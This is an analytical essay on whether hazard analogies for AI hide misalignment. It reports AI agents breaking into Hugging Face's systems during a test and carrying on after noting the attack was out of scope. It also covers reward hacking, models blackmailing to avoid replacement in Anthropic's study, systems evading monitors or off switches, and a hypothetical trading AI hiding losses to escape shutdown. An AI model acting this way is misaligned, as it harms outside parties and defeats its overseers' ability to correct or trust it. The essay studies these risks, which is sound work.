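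Perhaps OpenAI set the task badly. Fortune (2026) described the case in a similar way in July, writing that the AI "was just completing a task" and might not even have considered its actions cheating. The evidence that the tasks mattered is strong. OpenAI's version of the test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into as instructed. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the total but 93% of those that the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

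METR's findings contradict the other part of Fortune's description. Each agent had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and in the transcripts METR checked for this, the agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data, but such objections rarely changed what the agents did. Of about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human to the others' behaviour, and none in which an agent did so.

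Impossible tasks are also hard to avoid. OpenAI says it cannot ensure that every problem in its large training runs can be solved in the intended way, and customers will sometimes ask for impossible things too. Writing better tasks would not be enough to fix a system that breaks into another company's computers whenever it gets stuck.

Misalignment covers unwanted means as well as unwanted goals, so the case fits the definition. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The company's technical report traces part of the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a high score, so training reinforced the behaviour. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system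 earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating and attempts to get around the test environment's limits both increased during the training that led to the research model.

The three readings are compatible. A stronger barrier would have protected Hugging Face, and solvable tasks would have given far fewer agents a reason to look for a way out. Only the training helps to explain why so many agents carried on after writing that the attack was out of bounds. OpenAI seems to accept more than one reading, since according to CyberScoop (2026) it concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. But the word "misalignment" may suggest more than the evidence supports, because it covers both a system that cheats on the task it was given and one that pursues an entirely different goal.

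### Unwanted means or goals of its own

Most of what the agents did looks like pursuing an assigned goal by unwanted means. They sought internet access, passwords and computing power, which are textbook instrumental goals, but as far as METR could tell they sought them to pass the test. One agent that coordinated much of the work on the message board sent others to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the test. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, though an agent that valued access for its own sake would have had reason to continue. This is consistent with Soares's argument that a system with almost any goal will seek resources, but it doesn't support the idea that the agents had a separate goal of acquiring them.

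The help the agents gave one another is harder to explain this way. OpenAI had assigned each agent its own task, yet many spent time on work that could benefit only other agents. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own chance of passing, so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. Nobody had given them the goal of getting hundreds of other agents through the test. But many of those who took this risk were running out of time or believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they often had little to lose. METR also found that agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks. OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and the habit spread to situations where the tool was absent. If so, the agents acquired a tendency in training that nobody intended, and whether to call it a goal of their own is partly a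 matter of taste.

OpenAI's follow-up experiments give some support to each of the views set out earlier. When the company gave its models the instructions and software from its commercial coding product, their tendency to break into outside systems during the test fell to less than 1% of the earlier rate. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that ordinary precautions work. Someone who favours the simulator view would expect behaviour to change this much with the surrounding text. But the results are preliminary, and a tendency that appears only under some instructions could return when a customer writes different ones.

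OpenAI also has a commercial reason to make its systems more like agents. It says models that can work persistently for long periods are crucial for solving complex problems. In the same test, an agent allowed to work longer was more likely to probe the limits of its environment and end up on the message board. The persistence that makes a system useful on a hard but legitimate task may also lead it to look for forbidden routes when the task is impossible.

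To show that a system had a goal of its own, researchers would need to see it pursue the same outcome across different tasks, including some where that outcome did not help with the task. METR's investigation could not test this because its agreement with OpenAI excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to have serious incidents investigated for this kind of information, including the "motives" behind them.

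Other developers' systems have behaved in similar ways. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported at the time that the tests had been misconfigured. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute described tests in which agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had created fake online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies, according to Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). All of these cases come from security testing, where breaking into things is often the assigned task and developers have removed some of the usual safeguards, so they are weaker evidence about an AI system that answers customers' questions or pays invoices.

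The best-known experiment on whether AI systems have goals of their own is Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and that he was having an affair. Leading models from five developers blackmailed him in about 80% or more of the runs. Anthropic compared this behaviour to an insider threat. In some versions, the company's plans did not conflict with the model's assigned goal, and the prospect of replacement was enough to produce blackmail. This behaviour comes closer to pursuing a goal nobody assigned than anything in the Hugging Face case.

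Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. The researchers had put the compromising emails in front of the model and left it few other ways to avoid replacement, so a model that had learned from fiction might simply have continued the story in the obvious way. Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was artificial and said that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. But one of its results weakens the objection. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail much less often when it wrote that it was being tested (6.5% of runs) than when it wrote that the situation was real (55%).

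Part of the objection does not apply to the Hugging Face case, because nobody designed it to tempt the agents into an attack and the company they attacked was real. The case does not support the claim that models try to preserve themselves, because some of the agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer worked.

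## What does each of the four analogies leave out?

In the Hugging Face case, AI agents chose a target that nobody had asked them to attack, something bombs, pathogens, emissions and cigarettes never do. Whether comparing AI to one of them hides this possibility depends on how people use comparisons, which psychologists have studied for decades.

### How people reason from an analogy

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a theory of how people interpret analogies. She calls the familiar case the *base* and the new case the *target*. In "the atom is like the solar system", the solar system is the base and the atom is the target. According to the theory, people carry over relations between objects, such as the planets revolving around the sun, and drop attributes of single objects, such as the sun being yellow. They conclude that electrons revolve around the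 nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

Analogies don't carry over every relation. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but only the difference in mass is part of the analogy with the atom. According to Gentner, this is because mass belongs to a connected system of causes. If a planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet, but a change in temperature wouldn't affect the orbits. She calls this preference for connected systems the *systematicity principle*. It is why someone who hears that heat is like water will probably think of water leaking from a container rather than of the container's lid.

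People can then draw conclusions that the speaker never stated. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes how people line up what the two cases share and fill in whatever the target lacks to complete the pattern. Gentner calls these conclusions *candidate inferences* because people can still reject them. An inference should fit the rest of the comparison, be consistent with what the person already knows about the target, and be relevant to any goal the person has.

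Suppose a listener knows that a president orders the launch of a nuclear missile, that the missile destroys a city, and that the threat of retaliation discourages the president from giving the order. She then hears that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. She matches the AI system to the missile and the public to the city, which leaves the president without a counterpart. So she imagines a user who would turn the system on the public, such as a terrorist or a hostile government. She blames the user, because the president made the decision in the nuclear case. Her remedy is to threaten the user or keep the system away from them.

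For her to arrive at misalignment instead, the AI system would have to take the roles of both the missile and the president. An experiment on a very different analogy, reported in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* (Spellman and Holyoak, 1992), suggests that people may resist this. In the two days after the Gulf War began in January 1991, the researchers asked 122 students to imagine someone who thought Saddam Hussein was analogous to Hitler, and to match the other leaders and countries to those of the Second World War.

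The main analysis covered the 42 students who matched Iraq to Germany and gave usable answers for the other main roles. Of these, 21 matched George Bush to Franklin Roosevelt and the United States to itself during World War II, while 13 matched Bush to Winston Churchill and the United States to Britain. In total, 34 of the 42 matched Bush and the United States to a leader and that leader's own country, compared with about 22 if the two choices had been unrelated. Students also avoided matching two countries to the same one. Among those who found a match for Saudi Arabia, 8 of the 16 who had matched the United States to itself chose Britain, but none of the 7 who had matched the United States to Britain chose it again.

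Spellman and Holyoak's model allows one thing to take two roles, but mainly when nothing else fits either role well. With AI, many people, including presidents, could fill the president's role, so the model would predict that most listeners match the AI system to the missile and look for a person to launch it. This prediction is uncertain because it extends a result about wartime leaders to a very different subject. Also, 39 of the 122 students in the same survey gave no match for Bush, and someone who hears AI compared to a bomb may likewise never ask who would use it.

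### From an inference to a remedy

Americans who compared Saddam to Hitler in 1990 and 1991 tended to conclude that the United States should stop him by force, while those who compared the crisis to Vietnam tended to want to stay out. Spellman and Holyoak write that it is no great exaggeration to say the country "went to war over an analogy". But their survey measured how students matched the roles in the analogy, and people who already wanted a war may have chosen the Hitler comparison because it supported one.

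Experiments can separate the two explanations. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), 42 political science students recommended ways to resolve an invented international crisis. Similarities to past events affected their advice even when the similarities were irrelevant. That sample was small, and later work with far more people found modest effects. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (2024), Blair, Lendway and Schwartz ran three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans. When a president justified a foreign policy with a historical analogy, approval of his choice of strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher than when he gave no analogy. Other reasoned justifications raised approval about as much.

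Knowledge of the new case seems to matter. In two of the four experiments in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022), participants read a lesson that blamed the Second World War on either the harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 or the appeasement of Germany at Munich in 1938. They then read that the United States had been either tough or conciliatory in nuclear talks with Iran, and predicted what Iran would do. The researchers expected gloomier predictions when American policy matched the mistake in the lesson.

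Across all four experiments, the effect was close to zero, at 0.08 standard deviations. It was larger but still small, at 0.24, among people whose knowledge of the current situation was one standard deviation below average. This fits Gentner's point that people check inferences against what they already know. A listener who has read about AI agents attacking a company has a reason to reject the inference that an AI system does nothing until somebody uses it, but a listener who knows little about AI does not.

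People may also lose track of which ideas they inferred and which they read. In *Representational Change and Analogy*, Blanchette and Dunbar gave participants a description of one situation and then an analogous one. In a later memory test, participants wrongly recognised inferences from the analogy as sentences from the original description. Someone might similarly misremember an article about AI as having mentioned a malicious user, but this need not change what they believe about AI. *False memory for analogical inferences* reports two experiments and concludes that such errors show a changed memory of the text but not a changed understanding of its subject.

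### Five questions

The table answers five questions about each hazard, and then about a misaligned AI system. The answers for the hazards follow the story a listener is likely to know, which leaves out a good deal. For instance, a nuclear bomb can go off by accident.

| | Nuclear bomb | Pathogen | Emissions | Cigarette | Misaligned AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the harm? | The explosion and fallout | The infection | Gases that build up in the air | The smoke | The system's own actions |
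| Who decides? | Whoever orders its use | Nobody in a natural outbreak, an attacker in a deliberate one | Billions of people and firms, for reasons of their own | The smoker, misled by the company | People decide to build and run it, but the system chooses the harmful steps |
| Does it react to safeguards? | No, though its owner may | Yes, but only by evolving | No, though polluters may | No, though the company does | Yes, and it may plan ahead |
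| Who is to blame? | Whoever ordered its use | Nobody, an attacker or a careless laboratory | Everyone a little, large emitters most | The company | Perhaps its developer or user, though neither wanted the harm |
| What is the remedy? | Deter or disarm the owner | Vaccines, quarantine and safer laboratories | Emit less | Warnings, taxes and lawsuits | Correct its goals and keep the ability to stop it |

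The largest difference is in the second row, because the thing that causes the damage makes some of the decisions only in the last column.

### Bombs

A nuclear bomb can sit in a silo for decades without hurting anyone, so people usually worry about who has it. If they think about AI the same way, they will conclude that a powerful system is fairly safe as long as a responsible company or government controls it.

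That conclusion is reasonable if the danger is misuse, but it fails for misalignment. The directors of the company with the AI accounts system were honest, so keeping the system away from dishonest people would not have got their suppliers paid on time.

Nuclear deterrence is also an imperfect model for AI, because it depends on leaders who fear retaliation. A threat to switch off a misaligned system might discourage it from misbehaving if staying in operation helps with its goal, but it might also give the system a reason to disable the switch. Which happens would depend on the system's goal and on how likely it was to succeed, and the history of nuclear deterrence is little help in predicting either.

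### Pathogens

A pathogen is the most like a misaligned AI system of the four hazards, because it copies itself and evolves to get past defences. Someone who thinks of AI as a pathogen will at least expect safeguards to become less effective over time, whereas the bomb analogy gives no reason to expect this.

But pathogens adapt without looking ahead. Suppose one copy of a virus in 100,000 has a mutation that defeats drug A, and one in 100,000 has a mutation that defeats drug B. If the mutations are independent, only one copy in 10 billion defeats both. This is why doctors treat some infections with several drugs at once. The virus can't notice that it faces two drugs and look for a mutation that defeats both.

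Suppose a company has two programs that watch an AI system for harmful actions, and each misses one in 100,000. If their mistakes are independent and the system ignores the programs, both will miss only one harmful action in 10 billion. But a misaligned system that finds out what the programs look for can choose an action that both will miss, or look for a password that turns both off. Two programs may still be better than one, but the company can't rely on the figure of one in 10 billion, because the system is choosing its actions to avoid detection.

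In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, objects to the comparison on other grounds, starting with what each danger can attack. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little, have evolved defences and have been studied extensively. AI could also do damage through computers, courts, politics, infrastructure and the economy, few of which were designed to withstand an attack.

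His other two objections are about preparation. Health authorities have tested ways to limit a pandemic, and a treaty bans biological weapons. Manheim estimated that no more than a few thousand people were then working on managing the risks of AI, with perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have safety standards, and public bodies receive reports of disease. He found no equivalent for AI. He also noted that biologists tend to accept safety rules because the rules protect them, while many AI researchers opposed such rules and called the dangers theoretical.

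In the comments, one reader objected that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems. Another doubted that immunologists would call their field well understood, since they often cannot tell a vaccine developer in advance whether a new ingredient will trigger an autoimmune reaction. Manheim replied that immunologists have reliable, if expensive, ways to find out, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it, and even deployment is not much of a check on later misuse.

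Most of Manheim's case would apply even if AI systems never had goals. He mentions direct risks from AI agents at the start, but two of his three comparisons describe how far institutions have progressed, which can change. A law requiring companies to report AI incidents would make AI more like biology in this respect. It would not remove the difference between a virus that mutates by chance and an AI system that looks for a way around its monitors. So his essay is good evidence that lessons from biosecurity may not transfer to AI, but weaker evidence that the comparison hides misalignment.

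### Emissions

Climate change is a better comparison than the bomb in one way, because nobody has to want the harm. People burn fuel to heat their homes and get to work, and the warming is a by-product. Misalignment can also do great damage without anyone intending it. The comparison also fits competition between AI developers. Each country pays for its own cuts in emissions while the whole world shares the benefit, and an AI developer that slows down for safety may likewise bear the cost alone.

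A country that produces 1% of the world's emissions causes roughly 1% of the resulting warming, but if misalignment works as Carlsmith fears, a developer that runs 1% of the world's AI systems could be responsible for the one system that causes a catastrophe. Finding that system would then be more useful than reducing the total number of systems. The developer might also be among the catastrophe's first victims, so if it recognises the danger, it has a stronger reason to be careful than any single polluter has.

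Like the river behind the flood wall, the sea rises at the same rate whatever people do to protect themselves. CISAC's analogy with nuclear winter has the same limitation, because the smoke that blocks sunlight has no goal, and neither does carbon dioxide. Nuclear winter may still show how AI could disrupt connected systems better than an explosion does.

### Cigarettes

Although a cigarette has no goals, the company that sells it does. To protect their sales, cigarette makers responded to unwelcome research by calling for more of it. They also hid what they knew and resisted regulation. The company is therefore an agent, so the history of tobacco has more in common with misalignment than one would expect from the physical effects of smoking.

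Listeners who know this history will expect deception, but they may look for it only in the company. Suppose a regulator orders an AI developer to hand over its internal test results. If the developer has hidden evidence of danger, as the cigarette makers did, the order may expose it. But if the system behaved well only because it recognised the tests, the results will accurately show that it passed, and the regulator might wrongly conclude that it is safe. Both problems could occur together, since a company with a deceptive system may have its own reasons not to investigate.

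A cigarette mainly harms the person who smokes it, but a misaligned AI system can harm people who have never used it. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in the test that led to the attack on it. Second-hand smoke would be a closer comparison, and public smoking bans would be a closer remedy than health warnings, which help because a smoker who believes them can quit.

### Using a comparison for one purpose

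These differences may not matter if a speaker uses the comparison to make only one point. A commenter on Manheim's essay asked whether the similarities between himself and Manheim were more compelling than the differences. The answer depends on the topic. The two men are nearly identical if the topic is anatomy, but they may have little in common if it is films. On this view, a difference between AI and a pathogen counts against an argument only if the argument depends on the two being alike in that respect.

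Manheim agreed that careful people can separate the similarities from the differences, but said that in practice many do not. He gave examples of comparisons he would accept. One was that AI is worrying because its progress is exponential, and COVID-19 showed the need to intervene early. Another was that countries may pursue AI, as they have pursued biological weapons, because it seems powerful, without appreciating the danger if it escapes their control. He rejected the general statement that AI "needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are", which doesn't specify how the two are alike.

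The same commenter argued that people cannot do without analogies. Even the literal statement that AI runs on computer chips will remind a listener of other things that run on chips. If he is right, giving up the bomb analogy would leave many people thinking of something like a calculator or a phone, which also has no goals and is much less alarming than a bomb. Critics should therefore compare the effects of hazard analogies with those of whatever listeners would imagine instead.

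Lists of differences are also a poor guide to whether an analogy is useful. An online analysis gives several similarities and differences between AI and each of seven things it is compared to: aliens, the brain, climate change, electricity, the Industrial Revolution, the neocortex (the outer layer of the brain) and nuclear fission. It argues that no precedent closely matches AI across the more than 50 dimensions that matter for governance, which is a good reason not to rely on a single analogy. But an argument for early action may need an analogy to match AI on only one or two of those dimensions, and differences on the rest need not weaken the argument.

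The analysis covers two of the hazards discussed here, nuclear weapons and climate change. It notes that nuclear weapons lack intelligence and cannot copy or improve themselves, while AI systems are becoming more autonomous. For climate change, it lists differences such as the strength of the scientific consensus and the speed of change, but doesn't mention that AI systems might act on their own. Even someone listing the ways an analogy fails can overlook this difference. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that policymakers have misclassified AI by fitting it into inherited categories, and that a list of differences does not give them a workable model to use instead.

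The nuclear comparison can convey severity with very little detail. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares the two technologies "in terms of consequences rather than physics", because failures of either could be catastrophic and irreversible. Its examples for AI include agents "acting without alignment" and the use of AI for biological or cyber attacks. The comparison evidently did not keep misalignment out of the paper, but people who write about AI risk already know the idea, and a general audience may not.

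*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) acknowledges that no historical analogy captures AI perfectly but uses nuclear arms control anyway. It argues that the stakes are comparable, that people who work on AI already share some intuitions about deterrence, and that adding other comparisons, such as chemical weapons treaties or telecommunications standards, would fragment the argument. The choice is easier to defend here than in a general warning about AI, because governments decide to build and use military AI. The same reasoning would be riskier in an article about AI systems that act against their developers' wishes.

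A speaker can also use the differences to explain the danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) observes that differences between the two fields can sometimes make the comparison more useful for analysis. Gentner's work suggests how, since people who compare two cases tend to notice differences between things that play the same role in each. For example, a speaker can draw attention to misalignment by saying that a bomb does nothing until a person gives an order, but an AI agent might act without one. The listener needs to hear both parts of this contrast, and a headline or a 22-word statement may have room for only one.

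For misuse, the hazard analogies can be right about how the harm happens as well as how large it could be. If a terrorist uses an AI system to help design a pathogen, he decides to do the harm and deserves the blame, and denying him access is a sensible remedy. Much the same is true if he uses a bomb. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* notes that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while an AI model can spread cheaply once its developer has released it. Denying access would therefore be harder with AI, but it would still be right to try.

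Using several of the analogies together would correct some of their individual faults. Emissions show that harm can happen without anyone intending it, pathogens show that defences can fail over time, and tobacco shows that evidence of safety can be misleading. But in all four cases, either people make the decisions or nobody does, so a speaker who wants an audience to consider that an AI system might itself choose the harmful step would have to say so directly.

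## Is misalignment just another kind of accident?

Nobody wants an AI system to be misaligned, and many researchers have described the harm a misaligned system might cause as an accident. If they are right, an analogy that makes people think of accidents hides less of the problem than the critics claim.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may come from poor design. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, the robot might switch off its vision, or hide when people are around so they can't tell it about new messes.

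Misalignment is an accident in the broad sense used by Amodei and colleagues. They count as accidents both the robot with the mop, which doesn't understand electricity, and the robot that hides, which understands its situation quite well and hides because hiding works. They also include a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective, although they thought it more productive to study practical problems. They list deliberate abuse separately.

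An online post called *Proposal* recommends the label "accident risk" for talking to the public. In its imagined conversation, Bob tries to explain AI risk and Alice keeps asking whether he means misuse. When he says "accident risk", she thinks of car crashes and factories, and asks whether more laboratory testing would help. The post also argues that comparing AI to heavy machinery discourages people from projecting human desires onto it. One reader replied that the danger sounded more like war, because "the agency of our enemy" makes it frightening.

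The invented conversation supports that reader better than it supports the post. Bob warns Alice that the damage could spread far beyond the laboratory, but he doesn't mention that the system might behave well in the laboratory because it recognises the test. Alice now knows that he isn't talking about misuse, but she still has the wrong idea of what testing can show.

### Blame, competition and incentives

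In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk), the AI researcher Krueger (2023) argued against dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. He argued that "accident" makes a catastrophe sound unpredictable and excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain trying to destroy the world. He expects most of the danger to come from people who accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. He later added that he objected mainly to presenting the two as the only options.

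Several commenters doubted that "accident" excuses anyone. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes noted that the American presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. Rob Bensinger thought the main problem with the word was that it sounds minor, since people also use it when they break a plate. Olivier Coutu agreed with Krueger and reported that people who work in road safety are giving up the word.

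Byrnes also thought the distinction was too useful to give up. In his experience, newcomers sometimes assume that an AI catastrophe could only happen if somebody wanted it, even after he corrects them repeatedly, so thinking of it as an "accident" would be an improvement for them.

Most of this argument is about blame, which doesn't depend on whether the system has goals. A company can be negligent about a leaking pipe or about an AI system that conceals its actions. In a more relevant comment, Krueger said he expected people to match the concern either to science fiction about conscious machines or to "boring old robustness problems", in which a system fails under unfamiliar conditions. Policy writers have used "accident" in that narrower sense. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) traces the danger to the fragility of machine learning, which can make even advanced tools fail unpredictably.

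Krueger prefers to speak of *structural risk*, which comes from competition and incentives and may have no single culprit or fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed adding this perspective because talk of accidents and misuse focuses on the last step before the harm. Their example is an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake and that engineers had turned off the emergency brake. The engineers feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

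With a structural risk, changing one party's behaviour would barely change the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a disastrous AI system. The chance that at least one does is about 41% (1 − 0.9^5). If one company drops out, the chance is still 34%, and it may be higher if the others hurry to win its customers. A rule that halved the risk at all five companies would reduce the overall chance to 23%.

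Competition can explain why a developer releases a misaligned system despite warnings, but it doesn't explain what the system does next. Zwetsloot and Dafoe associate misuse with a malicious person's motives, and accidents with an engineer's patience, competence or caution. The agents in their scheme are all people, so someone could learn all three categories without ever considering an AI system that looks for a way around its safeguards.

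### Mistakes and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper whose authors include Dafoe, splits the accident category in two. A *mistake* is harm that an AI system doesn't know it will cause. For example, a system running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. *Misalignment* is harm that the system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. The paper keeps misuse and structural risks as separate categories.

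The paper groups risks by the remedies they need. It says the main driver of misalignment is that "The AI is an adversary", whereas mistakes happen because the world is complex. The authors expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. One of their remedies for mistakes is to make the system more capable. A more capable system might notice that the power line is worn, but if it were misaligned, it would also be better at hiding what it was doing.

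*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same distinction, describing accidents as harm that people or AI systems cause without realising the consequences. The distinction is blurry, though, because Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very loosely. For them, the word covers harm from a bias that the system has learned like an instinct, and cases where training has led the system to believe that a harmful action is good.

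A single case can also belong to several categories. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) asked whether researchers should drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment.

### What "malfunctions" suggests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, next to "reliability challenges" such as fabricated information and flawed code.

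A malfunction normally means that a machine fails to work properly, but the loss of control that the experts describe would require a system that works very well. It would need to carry out long plans, deceive people, recognise when it is being tested and get around monitoring, all of which a system that kept breaking down would do badly. The experts write that a misaligned system might "provide false information, conceal undesirable actions, or resist shutdown" to keep pursuing its goal.

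The experts also describe causes that fit their other headings. Somebody could direct a system to undermine human control, which would be malicious use. A society could also lose control passively by relying too much on AI for its decisions, and the experts discuss similar scenarios under systemic risks. The heading "malfunctions" at least doesn't imply that someone must have intended the harm.

Many people see a chapter's heading without reading the chapter. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, introduced the category as risks from "failures of AI systems". It gave fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice as examples, and then mentioned loss of control. The summary by IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, has the line "Malfunctions due to reliability challenges and possible loss of control". Someone reading that line would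 have no reason to imagine a system that conceals its actions. These are only two summaries, so they are weak evidence of what readers believe.

A heading can also describe the outcome without suggesting a cause. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, lists "Loss-of-control risk assessment" separately in its chapter on assessing risks.

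### Igniting the atmosphere, and Chernobyl

People who find the bomb misleading because somebody has to launch it can compare AI to a nuclear accident instead.

During the Manhattan Project, physicists considered whether the heat of an atomic explosion could fuse the nitrogen in the air and ignite the whole atmosphere. The reaction would spread only if the burning air produced energy faster than it lost it, and their calculations indicated that the reaction would not spread. Shortly before the first test, a colleague asked the mathematician Richard Hamming to check the arithmetic. Hamming thought the arithmetic was correct but could not vouch for the formulas, because "there could be no experiments at the needed energy levels".

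This story captures much of the worry about misalignment. Nobody wanted the outcome, no smaller test could settle the question, and there would have been no second try. It also suggests the sensible rule of leaving the thing switched off until somebody has shown it is safe.

But an AI system that read the argument for its own safety might find an action that breaks one of the argument's assumptions, while the nitrogen could not respond to the calculation. The physicists also had equations to work with, and developers have no comparable theory of what a new AI model will do.

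The Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 is a better guide to how organisations fail. Staff at the Soviet plant were running a safety test with some protective systems switched off, and the reactor had become unstable. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged because the control rods' graphite tips briefly sped up the reaction as they entered the core. Engineers had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but nobody had fixed the rods or added a warning to the operators' instructions.

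Chernobyl therefore includes the neglected warnings that concern Krueger, and it shows that an off switch can fail when people need it most. The rods sped up the reaction, but not in order to keep the reactor running. Engineers later modified the other reactors of the same design, which ran for years. None of those reactors found a new way to defeat the button, whereas a misaligned AI system might look for one.

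Comparing misalignment to an accident has an advantage over comparing it to a bomb, because people probably won't look for someone using the AI as a weapon. But they may still look for a fault and expect the danger to end once somebody repairs it.

### A trading system that hides its losses

Suppose a bank plans to switch off its AI trading system if the system loses more than $10 million in a quarter. Halfway through the quarter, the system has lost $14 million, but it has recorded $6 million of this in an account that the daily report leaves out. The directors see a loss of $8 million and leave it running. When an auditor finds the account, what the bank should do depends on why the system recorded losses there.

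| Label | What would have to be true | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A trader told the system to hide the losses | Dismiss the trader and restrict who can give the system instructions |
| Mistake | The system did not know that the report left the account out | Correct the report and test the system again |
| Misalignment | The system chose the account because the report left it out | Check its trades against outside records, limit the accounts it can use, and retrain or replace it |
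| Structural risk | The bank had dropped a second check on losses to keep up with faster rivals | Require every bank to keep the check |

More than one row can be true. Under Amodei and colleagues' definition, both the mistake and the misalignment would be accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would probably class both as malfunctions, although neither is a loss of control, since the bank can still switch the system off. The bank can't tell from these broader labels which of the two remedies it needs.

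Adding the missing account to the daily report could reveal more. If the system made a mistake, the next report will show the full $14 million loss. If it was hiding the losses, they may turn up somewhere else, perhaps in trades it has given inflated values. Seeing the full loss would not prove it was a mistake, because a system that wanted to hide the losses might have run out of places to put them.

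Treating misalignment as a mistake could make things worse. The bank might install a more capable version, which would hide losses more skilfully. Or it might penalise the system in training whenever a monitoring program found a hidden loss. Shah and colleagues warn that using a monitor in training may lead a system to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

Fixing the misalignment could also increase the risk of misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly do this, though other approaches could in principle avoid it. If the bank trained its system to follow instructions faithfully, the system would stop hiding losses to keep itself running, but it might hide them when a dishonest trader asked. The bank would then also need to control who gives the instructions.

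## Do audiences come away thinking of misuse or accident?

Critics claim that hazard analogies cause people to overlook misalignment. Testing this takes an experiment, because a survey can show whether people worry more about misuse than about AI systems that act on their own, but not whether analogies are the reason.

### What people fear

In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Travis M. reports in *What concerns people about AI?* that respondents worried most about misinformation, then scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. All three involve people using AI to deceive or control others. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" came seventh and superintelligence thirteenth. Every concern except the suffering of AI systems still averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned").

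The order is approximate. Many neighbouring concerns have overlapping 95% confidence intervals, so the concern in seventh place may not differ from those in sixth or eighth. The gap between the top three and the bottom twelve is more certain, because only the loss of jobs, in fourth place, has an interval that overlaps with any of the top three. These people worried more about the three leading kinds of misuse than about ceding control or superintelligence.

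Neither of the two lower-ranked concerns is exactly the same as misalignment. Clearer Thinking described ceding control as a gradual handover of decisions, such as which advertisements to run, and did not mention a system that resists anyone. Its longer description of superintelligence includes the argument about instrumental goals, in which an AI system told to make as much money as possible would try to prevent anyone from stopping it. But it also includes a scenario in which one person uses superintelligence to control the world, so someone who chose "extremely concerned" could have had either danger in mind.

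The list has little about accidents. The closest item, in tenth place, is probably bias and discrimination caused by flawed data or design. The ranking is therefore better evidence of how people see misuse than of whether they confuse misalignment with a breakdown.

Clearer Thinking also ran a small experiment within the survey, randomly assigning about half the participants to read the longer descriptions, with examples, and the rest to read only one-sentence definitions. Average concern was 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer descriptions, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This average covers all 16 concerns, so it doesn't show whether the passage on superintelligence changed anyone's mind.

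People who worried about one thing also tended to worry about the others. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48. Someone can therefore rank scams above superintelligence and still take both seriously.

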